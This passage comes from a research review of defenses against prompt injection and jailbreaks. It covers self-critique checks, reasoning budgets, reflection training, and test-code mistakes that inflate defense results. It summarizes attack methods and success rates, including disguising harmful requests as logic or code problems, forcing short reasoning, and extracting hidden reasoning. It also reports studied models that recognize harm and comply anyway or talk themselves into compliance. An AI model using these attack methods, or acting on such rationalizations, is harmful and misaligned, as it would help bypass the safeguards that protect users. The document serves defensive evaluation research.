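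Self-reflection did much better in earlier tests. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it detected at least 98.7% of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have worked, and it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless email summaries. On the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, it detected 91% to 99% and wrongly flagged none. Those tests used email instead of a calendar, so the change of model may not be the only reason fixed attacks did so much better on Gemini 2.0.

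The wording of the check also made a large difference. Shi and colleagues tried three descriptions of prompt injection, and self-reflection detected between 23% and 82% of attacks, depending on the description. Detection was also much better when the model reflected on the whole prompt instead of only the retrieved text. An operator could probably improve on the version in the adaptive test, but would have to repeat the adaptive attacks to confirm it.

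The fixed test can also be very misleading for other kinds of defense, as happened with the next model, Gemini 2.5. Google DeepMind trained it on examples of prompt injection. A set of attacks that had worked 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 then worked only 18% of the time, but a new TAP attack in the calendar scenario worked 94.6% of the time. Shi and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better are sometimes easier to attack, which is similar to what we would expect for self-critique from the composition argument.

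All of these tests used the model on its own. Google's released products add further safeguards, so the rates don't show how often an attack would work on an ordinary Gemini user.

### A check that never reads the attacker's text

One prompted check in the Gemini experiments held up much better. A separate model saw only the user's request and Gemini's proposed action, not the calendar text, and judged whether the action made sense for that request. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time and adaptive attacks at most 3%.

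The attacker could influence this check only through the action itself, so fooling it would require making Gemini propose an action containing text that misled the check. Brown and colleagues carried out the same kind of two-step attack against checks that read answers. The automated attacks on Gemini apparently had little success finding such an attack.

The scenario also suited the defense. A user who asks for a summary hasn't asked to change the event, so any attempt to change it looks suspicious. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the check would have more trouble if the user had asked Gemini to forward some emails and the attacker only changed the recipient. They also did not measure how often the check would block legitimate actions.

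This design has no direct equivalent for jailbreaks. It works because the user's request is trustworthy and the check can compare everything else with it. A jailbreak check that reads only the answer has no trusted text to compare it with.

### Measuring the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, measured how much seven prompt injection defenses suffer when the attacker adapts. None of the seven is a self-critique defense, and Nasr and colleagues had already attacked all of them. The new study used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, and ran five fixed attacks and six black-box adaptive attacks in AgentDojo. The table gives the success rate of the best attack of each type:

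| Defense | Qwen, fixed | Qwen, adaptive | Llama, fixed | Llama, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 57.5% | 30.5% | 35.0% |
| Spotlighting | 45.7% | 52.5% | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 25.5% | 27.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| PromptGuard | 31.2% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| PIGuard | 5.7% | 50.0% | 3.1% | 35.0% |
| Data Sentinel | 33.6% | 50.0% | 23.1% | 25.0% |
| MELON | 6.0% | 30.0% | 6.4% | 32.5% |
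| MetaSecAlign | 4.5% | 25.0% | 9.3% | 20.0% |

Averaged over the seven defenses, the rate on Qwen rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. It rose less on Llama, by 11.5 percentage points, so the average increase across the two models was 15.8 points.

This figure mixes the effect of adapting to the defense with other differences between the two sets of attacks. The fixed attacks ran on 420 test cases, but the adaptive attacks ran on only 40 because they needed too many resources to run on all 420. He et al. chose those 40 because a simple attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. The success rate against the undefended models also rose by an average of 7.9 points, half of the average gap, even though there was no defense to adapt to. This rise presumably comes from the more vulnerable cases and from the adaptive attacks being stronger in general.

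The defenses also varied widely around the average. Spotlighting had done little against fixed attacks on Qwen, so it had little protection to lose. PIGuard had done very well against fixed attacks on both models, but it gave almost no protection against the best adaptive attack on Qwen and none on Llama. MELON lost nearly all of its protection on Llama and about half on Qwen. These differences are much too large to be explained by the choice of cases, but smaller ones are uncertain because each of the 40 cases is worth 2.5 points. Scores on fixed attacks favored PIGuard over Prompt Sandwiching, but Prompt Sandwiching protected both models better against adaptive attacks.

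The adaptive attacks' success rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, whose search attack succeeded at least 69% of the time against Prompt Sandwiching on every model they tested. Stronger defenses probably don't explain the difference, because even without a defense, the new study's best adaptive attack succeeded only 57.5% of the time on Qwen and 35% on Llama. Small models sometimes fail at the attacker's task for the same reasons they fail at the user's, and these two completed only 62% and 48% of ordinary tasks when no one was attacking them. The attacks may also have been weaker.

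He and colleagues designed their own defense, RETA, which trains the model to explain before each action whether the action follows from the user's request. No adaptive attack succeeded against it more than 7.5% of the time. Like the check that compared Gemini's actions with the user's request, RETA depends on that request being trustworthy, so it wouldn't transfer directly to jailbreaks.

In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly wrote that it should not trust the injected instruction, then followed it anyway. Wang, Wu and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between what a model concluded and what it did in a defense that rewrites answers.

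### A prompted check in a released product

OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of safety tools for developers, includes prompted checks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. HiddenLayer's report *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025) describes getting harmful output past these checks with a simple attack. HiddenLayer sells security products and has a commercial interest in showing that such defenses fail. However, the prompt for the jailbreak check is public, so other researchers can test the claim.

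McCauley and Schulz blame using the same type of model to answer and to check, which is a version of the shared-weakness argument. A successful attack is consistent with that explanation, but also with a check that is simply easy to fool.

The jailbreak check is also narrower than most self-critique defenses. According to HiddenLayer, OpenAI's documentation says that it should flag attempts to manipulate the model, such as role-playing scenarios or disguised text, but not requests that are merely harmful. A plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions should pass this check, and the generator would have to refuse it. To get past the check, an attacker therefore only needs to hide the attempt to manipulate the model.

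## Experiments with models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and companies often hide this text from users. The model can use the chain of thought to consider whether a request is harmful, which moves the check inside the model.

Developers can train a model to identify the relevant safety policy and reason about it before answering, as in deliberative alignment, a method from researchers at OpenAI. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a strong reasoning model receives a request and the policy for that type of request, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. Developers then train a second model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone. *STAR-1* (2025) is a public set of about 1,000 such examples, with policies adapted from those of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

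Some versions need no training. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) proposes inserting safety rules near the end of a model's reasoning, then running a final audit before the model answers.

Some self-critique defenses use ordinary code to block an answer when the critique finds harm. Nothing similar enforces the conclusion of a chain of thought, so a model can write that a request is harmful and then answer it.

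### More reasoning in OpenAI's models

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether more reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They requested different levels of reasoning effort and measured how much computation the models used. They did not train the models against the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

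Most of the tests had clear right answers. In one, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to cause a particular wrong answer, either by filling the passage with examples of the wrong behavior or by having another language model revise the passage over up to 25 attempts. For any fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate approached zero as the model reasoned longer. The rate sometimes rose at first, apparently because a model that reasoned very little couldn't follow the attacker's instructions either.

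More reasoning also reduced the success rate of instructions hidden in web pages to zero in most settings. It weakened a white-box attack that directly optimized the numbers representing the attacker's text, but a large enough version of this attack still worked well at the levels of reasoning tested.

The researchers applied 35 published jailbreaks to 60 harmful requests and scored the worst tenth of the responses to each request. These scores improved almost steadily with more reasoning. But a language model that could write its own attacks and revise them after each failure succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

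Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the scorer. The attacker often removed the harmful purpose from the request and got general information that OpenAI's policies may allow, but the scorer still graded the answer against the original request. They compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but can't resolve every ambiguity in it. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the experiment can't show whether reasoning helps against adaptive jailbreaks.

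A test with human attackers is more informative. Forty people, who did not know how much reasoning o1-preview was using, attacked it until they had 20 successful prompts for each of five reasoning levels. The researchers then tried each prompt at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
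| Success rate of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

A successful attack took roughly twice as much work at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest. Each average is based on only 20 successes, so the small differences among the middle levels mean little. Fewer than one in five prompts found elsewhere worked at the highest level, but people who attacked that level directly still found 20 that did.

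An attacker can also get a model to reason less. This made o1-mini considerably easier to attack, though an operator can watch for unusually short reasoning. However, at every level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues think the model sometimes gets stuck in unproductive loops. Fortune (2025) describes another study in which attack success rose from 27% with minimal reasoning to at least 80% with extended reasoning.

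### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They set a reasoning budget of 100 to 16,000 tokens. If the model reached the limit, their software ended the reasoning and prompted it for a final answer. If the model stopped early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue.

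Most models got better at resisting prompt injection and protecting secrets in their instructions when they had a larger reasoning budget. QwQ-32B resisted about 35% of injections with the smallest budget and 75% with the largest. Its success at protecting secrets rose from about 60% to 80%.

There was no such improvement for harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, for instance, refused about 70% of them at every budget. Wu and colleagues suggest, as Zaremba and colleagues did, that harmful requests are too ambiguous for extra reasoning to help. Another possible reason is that the prompts in the other two tests specified exactly what to protect or ignore, which gave the model a clear rule to reason about.

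Longer reasoning made the models less robust when the researchers judged only the reasoning and ignored the final answers. By this measure, one model's resistance to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning budget grew. Resistance to harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%. Longer reasoning gave the models more chances to write something they shouldn't, even though the attacks had not improved.

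Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing forbidden material, whatever came before it, then for L tokens:

P(at least one forbidden token) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

With p = 0.0001, the probability is at least 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. But p need not stay above a fixed minimum, because a model that has firmly decided to refuse may have almost no chance of revealing anything in the rest of its reasoning.

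How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. Someone attempting a prompt injection usually wants to change the final answer or action, so a bad sentence in the reasoning may do no harm. But an attacker who wants a secret or dangerous instructions can read them in the reasoning, and a self-critique check that covers only the final answer would miss them.

Hiding the reasoning only partly helps. In a public competition, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts. A model that can use tools while it reasons may also take a harmful action before it writes an answer. In a simulation of this with Phi-4-reasoning, resistance to injected instructions fell from 100% to about 87% as the budget grew.

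Companies have since published prompt injection results for much newer models. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, using extended reasoning in a graphical interface, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. VentureBeat also reports that when Opus 4.8 acted as a browser agent with reasoning on, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. With safeguards on and reasoning off, the rate was zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. This is impressive progress, but the models differ in much more than their reasoning, so comparing them doesn't show what reasoning contributed.

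### Extra reasoning and familiar inputs

Zaremba and colleagues also tested a version of o1 on altered images, where reasoning helped much less. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time at first and 39% of the time at the highest level of computation shown.

To explain this, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps more when a model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. A model can apply an instruction such as "ignore the text in the image" only if it can still make sense of the image. Training on altered images should therefore make later reasoning more useful.

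To test this, they compared three similar models that read images and text. LLaVA had no training on altered images, FARE had a little, and Delta2 had a lot. A white-box attacker changed an image step by step to make the model give a particular wrong answer about an object's shape, color or texture. They increased computation crudely, by repeating in the prompt text that contradicted the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed, with a limit on how much each pixel could change on a 255-point scale.

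| Model | Pixel limit | Steps, no added text | Steps, text repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 16 | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| LLaVA | 64 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2 | 64 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At the higher limit on image changes, the added text made Delta2 about two and a half times as hard to attack but barely helped the others. It helped FARE more at the lower limit, which also fits the hypothesis because the attacked images stayed closer to FARE's training images. Each average covers only 12 attacks, and FARE's results at the lower limit varied a lot.

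McDonald and colleagues also tested models on the kind of altered images that had fooled o1. Reasoning step by step raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for Delta2, 9.5 for FARE and 6.5 for LLaVA. They count only the first two gains as statistically significant, but with 200 images the differences between the gains could easily be due to chance. Better evidence comes from InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model they tested before and after training its vision component on altered images. Reasoning for thousands of tokens significantly improved its accuracy on attacked images only after that training.

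None of these experiments involved jailbreaks. If the hypothesis also holds for text, extra reasoning would help most against attacks that resemble something in the model's training and least against unfamiliar ones. That would be a serious limitation, because an adaptive attacker can keep looking for inputs the training did not cover.

### Recognizing harm and answering anyway

More reasoning is useful only if the model acts on its conclusions. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, ran 2,000 prompts from a collection of harmful requests and jailbreaks on several reasoning models. They used one model to check whether each answer was harmful and another to check whether the reasoning had identified the risk. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analyzed, the reasoning had identified the risk, but the model answered anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was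 93.7%.

In more than half of these cases, the model reasoned that adding a warning would be enough. In most of the others, it invented an innocent explanation for the request, such as that the user might be a student.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that this can happen without any attack. They studied open models that developers had trained further on mathematics, science or code. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly worded harmful requests. Afterward, they did so for 60% to 95%. In 20% to 60% of these harmful answers, the model had first generated a rationale for helping in its reasoning.

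Mao and colleagues report a larger share, probably in part because they counted any case where the model noticed a risk and then gave an unsafe answer. Yong and Bach required at least one sentence in which the model justified answering anyway.

They also tested whether these sentences cause the harmful answers or merely accompany them. When one appeared, they had the model regenerate it until it contained no excuses, keeping all the earlier reasoning the same. The original sentences lowered the signal for harm in the model's activations and raised the signal for compliance, while the replacements barely changed either. Artificially raising the harm signal after one of the original sentences brought back many refusals.

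Training can reduce the problem. Yong and Bach added 50 safety examples from STAR-1 to one model's reasoning training, and the model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests. About 37% of its safe responses still contained excuses in the reasoning, but it refused in spite of them.

Mao and colleagues trained models to add a self-check after faulty reasoning. This lowered the success rate of PAIR attacks on Qwen3-32B from 80% to 23%. Training on corrected reasoning instead of added self-checks lowered it to 17%. Both are large improvements, but many attacks still succeeded.

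### Training a model to interrupt itself

In *REFLECTOR*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop and correct themselves partway through an answer. They focused mainly on jailbreaks that disguise a request so that its harmful purpose becomes clear only as the model works through it.

The training examples began as answers to 1,500 disguised requests, with each answer cut off at a random point. GPT-5 then added a short reflection on what had gone wrong and a safe continuation. The model was trained on these examples and 500 ordinary ones, then with reinforcement learning. A harmless final answer scored 1 point and a harmful one scored 0. If the model had reflected, a harmless answer scored 0.3 points more and a harmful one 0.3 points less.

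In one test, the prompt contained examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request. The table shows the share of attacks that failed against Llama 3.1 8B before and after training.

| Harmful examples in the prompt | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 100% |
| 2 | 32% | 98% |
| 4 | 9% | 83% |
| 8 | 2% | 78% |
| 16 | 0% | 72% |

The trained model did far better, but its defense rate was still falling at 16 examples, the most tested. With four or more examples, the model had reflected every time it resisted the attack. Ma and colleagues don't say how often it reflected but still gave a harmful answer, so it's unclear whether it failed because it didn't reflect or because reflecting didn't help.

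The example-based attack did not adapt to the training. Only one test targeted the training, by preventing the model from writing the special marker that introduces a reflection. The defense rate against one disguised attack fell only slightly, from 92.3% to 90.8%, so the model does not depend on the marker. But blocking individual tokens requires control over how the model generates text, which most users of a hosted model don't have.

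The trained model also resisted 90% of attacks by a tool that searches for effective strategies, compared with 5% for the original model, and 91% of attacks spread over a conversation, compared with 21%. Both attacks are existing methods that adapt as they run. Nobody searched specifically for inputs that would stop the model from reflecting or lead its reflection to the wrong conclusion, so an attacker who knows how the training works may succeed much more often than these rates suggest.

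### What carries over to prompted checks

Ma and colleagues also tested a version of Llama that only had instructions to reflect as it answered. The table shows the share of attacks that failed:

| Attack | No defense | Prompted reflection | Trained reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 83.4% | 81.2% | 96.0% |
| GCG | 78.4% | 81.2% | 94.2% |
| ReNeLLM | 42.7% | 48.5% | 97.1% |
| PAP | 38.3% | 45.6% | 93.7% |
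| DrAttack | 29.8% | 34.0% | 95.5% |
| DRA | 10.0% | 15.0% | 92.3% |

Prompting helped by at most about seven points, and training helped far more. The training examples used only DRA, but versions trained on the other disguised attacks did almost as well against DRA, so the model had not simply memorized one kind of disguise.

This is good evidence that training a model to reflect can work much better than prompting it to reflect within the same answer. It is weaker evidence against self-critique defenses that check a request or answer in a separate query, where the model has no half-finished answer to continue.

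Yong and Bach's results are more encouraging for such a separate check. When asked whether each request was safe or unsafe, the same models labeled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests unsafe, including many they would otherwise have answered. A check on the request could have blocked nearly all the harmful requests. This supports the argument that judging and answering are separate tasks, and suggests that a check can succeed where the answering model fails, even if the two share weights. But the test included no harmless requests, so it gives no false positive rate, and no one tried to fool the check.

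An operator should also be careful about showing the generator's reasoning to the check. Yong and Bach found that the excuses one model writes can jailbreak other models, so the check might accept them too. But if the check doesn't see the reasoning, it could miss harmful details there that the system shows to the user.

Reasoning models can run a prompted check, but they need enough tokens to finish reasoning and give a verdict. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a test in which o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the risk of 50 adversarial and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 500 tokens, all three were almost perfect. With a limit of 16, they used every token on reasoning and returned no ratings. A system that treated a missing rating as "safe" would have let every attack through without the attacker doing anything to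 the check.

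## Audits of what the check was shown and which part of the system refused

A low attack success rate doesn't show whether the check or the generator refused, so a weak check in front of a cautious generator can look like a strong defense. Zhang and colleagues separated the two kinds of refusal and examined what text each defense received. They tested models that read both images and text, and most of the checks were trained classifiers, so the numbers do not apply to self-critique. But the two problems they found could affect tests of almost any check that reads the request.

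### Refusals by the check and by the generator

Most of the checks in this study read the request first and pass it to the generator only if they don't block it, so the check and the generator can't both refuse the same request. Zhang and colleagues counted the check's refusals by searching for exact copies of its stock refusal, then used a language model to find the generator's refusals among the remaining answers. Anyone who saved the answers from an old experiment can do the same without rerunning it.

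One audit put WildGuard, a classifier that reads only text, in front of two open models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, and sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in each test. One setting put the plainly worded request in an image, and the text only told the model to answer the question shown there. The other two disguised the request as code to complete or as a problem in formal logic.

| What WildGuard read | Blocks by WildGuard | Refusals by the generator | WildGuard's share of refusals | Attack success rate |
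|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% | 7% (InternVL3), 59% (Pixtral) |
| The disguised attack, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The plain request behind the disguised attack | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

An attacker can create the first two settings, but the third can only occur in a test, because a deployed check never receives the plain request behind a disguised one.

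WildGuard blocked nothing in the first setting because it never received the image, but it blocked all 100 of the same requests when they arrived as text. A prompted check that reads only a request's text would also miss harmful content in an image, although a check on the answer might still catch the harm there.

InternVL3's own refusals hid this failure almost completely. With WildGuard as the check, InternVL3 refused 91 of the 100 requests in images, while a system with GuardReasoner-VL, a classifier that also reads images, refused all 100. The two systems look about equally safe, but WildGuard blocked none of the requests and GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99. The difference was obvious with Pixtral, which is less cautious. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a check, 59% with WildGuard and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

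However, a check can produce a large share of the refusals without preventing much harm. When the plain requests were given as text, WildGuard produced 100% of the refusals for both generators. This reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 0% for Pixtral, but only from 5% to 0% for InternVL3, which would have refused nearly all the requests anyway. The check's pass rate avoids this problem because it counts only attacks that the generator complied with. WildGuard also blocked 13% of ordinary harmless requests and 78% of harmless requests chosen because they look harmful, so part of its success came from being strict.

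The same count needs a small change when a model critiques its own answers. The generator runs first, so the check may block an answer that was already a refusal. An experimenter can separate the generator's refusals from the check's by saving the generator's original answer.

Refusals in commercial systems can also come from different parts of the system. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts, most of them harmless, to six models and used information from the providers' interfaces to identify blocks. For Claude Opus 5, a classifier outside the model stopped 794 prompts, and the model itself refused 790. The classifier made 74% of the refusals on harmless requests that look harmful. The other five models had far fewer blocks or none. A product's refusals can therefore be a poor measure of the model's own behavior.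 Jordan did not test jailbreaks, so these figures don't show which part of the system stops attacks.

Even outsiders can usually tell a block from a model's own refusal. Hackett and Garraghan (2026) did so in *Behind the Refusal* with an average F1 score of 98% (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). Researchers who run the defense themselves can count each type without extra work, so they have little reason to report only the total.

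### Giving the defense the undisguised request

The 99% result comes from a mistake that is easy to make when testing a defense against disguised attacks:

1. The benchmark supplies a plainly worded harmful request.
2. The attack turns it into something that looks different, such as a logic problem.
3. The test code sends the disguised version to the generator.
4. The defense has a prompt of its own with a blank for the user's request, and the test code fills the blank with the plain request from the benchmark.

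The hard part for the defense is recognizing the harm behind the disguise, and in step 4 the test code does this for it.

Zhang and colleagues found the largest effect with ECSO, a defense that Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*. Of the tested defenses, ECSO is the closest to self-critique because it uses only prompts to make the model check its own answer. The model first answers the request and image. It then takes the request and its answer as input and classifies the answer as harmful or not. If the answer is not classified as harmful, the user gets it. Otherwise, the model describes the image with the request in mind, then answers the request again using the description instead of the image. The last prompt also includes an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

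Gou and colleagues designed ECSO this way because attaching an image made models much easier to misuse. On one set of harmful requests, four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time with an image, but nearly always without one. Yet when the models judged 1,000 answers that one of them had written, two were right more than 95% of the time. This supports the separate-task argument, although nobody had tried to fool the models as they judged.

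In the original study's main test, on LLaVA-1.5-7B, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from 49% to 86%, averaged over eight types of harm. (The paper reports an average of 32% for the undefended model, but its figures for the eight types average 49%, which also fits the improvement it reports.) ECSO wrongly flagged at most 4.6% of answers to harmless questions. In the paper's equations, every prompt contains the user's exact request, so the original study shows no sign of the mistake.

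The choice of text matters in tests of ECSO against disguised attacks. The version of ECSO that Zhang and colleagues ran checks an answer only if the user has attached an image. So they attached an unrelated one, a picture of a caption about a mountain landscape, and measured how much the attack success rate fell.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with the request disguised as code, the rate fell from 68% to 5% when ECSO's prompts contained the plain request. When the prompts contained only what the attacker had sent, the rate fell by 3 points, which was no longer statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 13-point fall to a 7-point rise). Attaching the picture without ECSO changed the rates by no more than 6 points in a later test of this model and GPT-4o mini, so the picture itself wasn't responsible for the large drop.

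Zhang and colleagues collected the 63-point and 3-point results on different days, and hosted models can change between days. When they repeated both tests in a single run, the benefit with the attacker's text was 11 points, which was still not significant. The exaggeration is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the original 60 points, but it is still very large.

ECSO did better in some other tests. When it read only the attacker's text, it kept a significant benefit of 15 to 27 points in three of seven combinations of hosted model and disguise. Showing ECSO the plain request instead exaggerated the benefit by 18 to 60 points in six of the seven. In the seventh, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECSO did slightly better with the attacker's text.

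### Where the plain request has an effect

To see whether other defenses have the same problem, Zhang and colleagues compared WildGuard, ECSO and SemanticSmooth on the two open models. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) introduced SemanticSmooth in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. It rewords a request in several ways, for example by summarizing or translating it, and has the generator answer each version. A judge decides which answers are refusals, and the system returns one of the answers from the majority. The table shows attack success rates:

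| Defense | Generator and disguise | No defense | Defense read the attack as sent | Defense read the plain request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | InternVL3, code | 57% | 48% | 1% |
| WildGuard | InternVL3, logic | 39% | 25% | 1% |
| WildGuard | Pixtral, code | 60% | 44% | 1% |
| WildGuard | Pixtral, logic | 51% | 31% | 1% |
| ECSO | InternVL3, code | 50% | 48% | 12% |
| ECSO | InternVL3, logic | 50% | 43% | 26% |
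| ECSO | Pixtral, code | 53% | 52% | 29% |
| ECSO | Pixtral, logic | 43% | 47% | 35% |
| SemanticSmooth | InternVL3, code | 57% | 2% | 3% |
| SemanticSmooth | InternVL3, logic | 39% | 30% | 33% |
| SemanticSmooth | Pixtral, code | 60% | 2% | 3% |
| SemanticSmooth | Pixtral, logic | 51% | 47% | 49% |

Showing the check the plain request instead of the actual attack made the most difference to WildGuard, whose decision depends entirely on the text it reads. WildGuard reduced the attack success rate by 9 to 20 points when it read the actual attack, but would have appeared to reduce it by 38 to 59 points if tested on the plain request. ECSO had no significant benefit in any of the four tests with the actual attack, but would have appeared to work in three of the four with the plain request.

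SemanticSmooth's results hardly changed because only its judge received the plain request, after the generator had answered the reworded attacks. This changed almost every answer the system returned, but rarely changed whether the answer was harmful. SemanticSmooth's protection against the code disguise came from the rewording and would presumably carry over to real use, at least until attackers adapted.

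Zhang and colleagues repeated all these tests and found the same ranking, with the largest exaggeration for WildGuard and none for SemanticSmooth. One of the ECSO gaps fell from 23 points to 10, so the ranking is more reliable than the individual figures.

They also replaced the disguised attack with the plain request in one ECSO prompt at a time. Changing only the prompt for the harm verdict moved the attack success rate by at most 4 points, although they had predicted that this prompt would matter most. Changing the prompt for the new answer had a much larger effect with the code disguise, reducing the rate from 48% to 30% on InternVL3 and from 52% to 26% on Pixtral. With this change, the models were answering an ordinary harmful request with an instruction to be harmless, and InternVL3 refused 96% of plain requests even without a defense. With the logic disguise, no single prompt made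 a significant difference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the plain request does not make ECSO better at detecting attacks. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because it counted harmful final answers instead of correct verdicts. Even if the verdict prompt flagged more answers, ECSO would still write the replacements from the disguised attack, and those could be just as harmful. In a self-critique defense that blocks flagged answers, every additional correct verdict would lower the attack success rate. The small effect of ECSO's verdict prompt therefore shouldn't reassure anyone testing such a defense.

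### How test code makes the mistake easy

ECSO's reference implementation fills all of its prompts from a single field for the user's request. This works when the request and the attack are the same text. In a disguised attack they differ, so a programmer who faithfully copies the design has to choose which one to put in the field. Nothing in the code indicates that the choice matters, and the program runs normally either way.

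Zhang and colleagues also read the released code of four other projects and of MM-SafetyBench, the benchmark behind ECSO's main result. The benchmark stores the plain request and the text the attacker sends side by side in the same record, without marking which is which. One defense's code stored the plain request but never used it. Another defense read only the model's answers, so the mistake could not occur there. A third project kept the two texts in separate fields and documented the purpose of each, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

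They found no other published result that this mistake had inflated. The only confirmed case is in their own ECSO experiments, so the audit shows that the mistake is easy to make, not that it is common. *OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) already gives the correct procedure, defining defenses that process the input, including ECSO, as receiving the attacker's text and image, although a correct definition in a paper doesn't guarantee that the code follows it.

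### The same mistake in a text-only critique

This can go wrong without an image. Suppose a critique prompt has two blanks, one for the user's request and one for the model's answer, and asks whether the answer is harmful. A benchmark record contains a plain question about breaking into a house, which an attack disguises as an abstract problem about sets of doors and keys. The generator's solution contains the burglary advice in the same abstract terms.

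If the test code puts the plain question in the first blank, the check knows what to look for and can match the doors and keys to a burglary. If it puts in the abstract problem, the check sees what appears to be a logic exercise with a correct solution. Say the generator complies with 60 of 100 requests like this one. The check might flag 57 of the 60 answers in the first case and 24 in the second. The attack success rate would be 3% in one test and 36% in the other, with the same model, the same answers and the same critique prompt. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the effect for a text-only critique.)

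This mistake can't affect a check that reads only the answer, like the yes-or-no question of Phute and colleagues, because its prompt doesn't include the request. Defenses that rewrite answers may be especially vulnerable, because the request often appears in both the critique prompt and the rewriting prompt. In the experiments of Wang, Wu and colleagues, one attack kept working because the system repeated the original request, with the attack still in it, before the rewrite. Inserting the benchmark's plain request there instead would have removed the attack and probably made the defense look far better.

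Experimenters can catch the mistake by saving every prompt the check receives and comparing its full text with what the attacker sent. When Zhang and colleagues audited their own stored inputs, comparing only the beginnings made 100 different inputs look identical, because the disguised requests shared a long opening.

### Why an adaptive attack would not reveal it

An adaptive attacker keeps changing how a request is disguised, but the code in a faulty test gives the check the same plain request every time. A check that reads only requests will then return the same verdict, apart from any randomness in the model. The attacker can try thousands of variations without making progress, and the experimenter may take this as strong evidence that the defense is robust.

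If the check also reads the answer, the attacker has some influence over the check through what the generator writes, as in the two-step attacks of Brown and colleagues. But the check has an advantage it wouldn't have in real use, so the measured attack success rate will probably still be too low. If an attack makes no progress against a check, that is a good reason to look at what the check was reading.

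Zhang and colleagues point out that Kerckhoffs's principle limits what an experimenter may hide from the attacker, but not what the experimenter may reveal to the defense. A sound test has to get both right. Their tests address only the second, because they ran no adaptive attacks. An attacker who adapted to WildGuard or ECSO might well succeed more often than even the honest tests suggest.

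## How scoring choices change the attack success rate

Even if the check receives exactly what the attacker sent, the experimenter still has to decide which final answers count as harmful. A test can produce thousands of answers, so most researchers leave this to an automated scorer. The scorer's mistakes directly affect the attack success rate, even though the scorer isn't part of the defense.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave no definition. Wan and colleagues also ran GCG on Llama 2 and Llama 3 and had eight scorers judge the same 1,040 answers. The attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the scorer and the model.

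All eight scorers agreed about 928 of the answers, nearly all of which they rated harmless. They disagreed about the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator had labeled harmful. This is a particular problem for tests of defenses, because a very low attack success rate depends on a few answers, and those may well be the ones scorers disagree about.

### Four kinds of scorer

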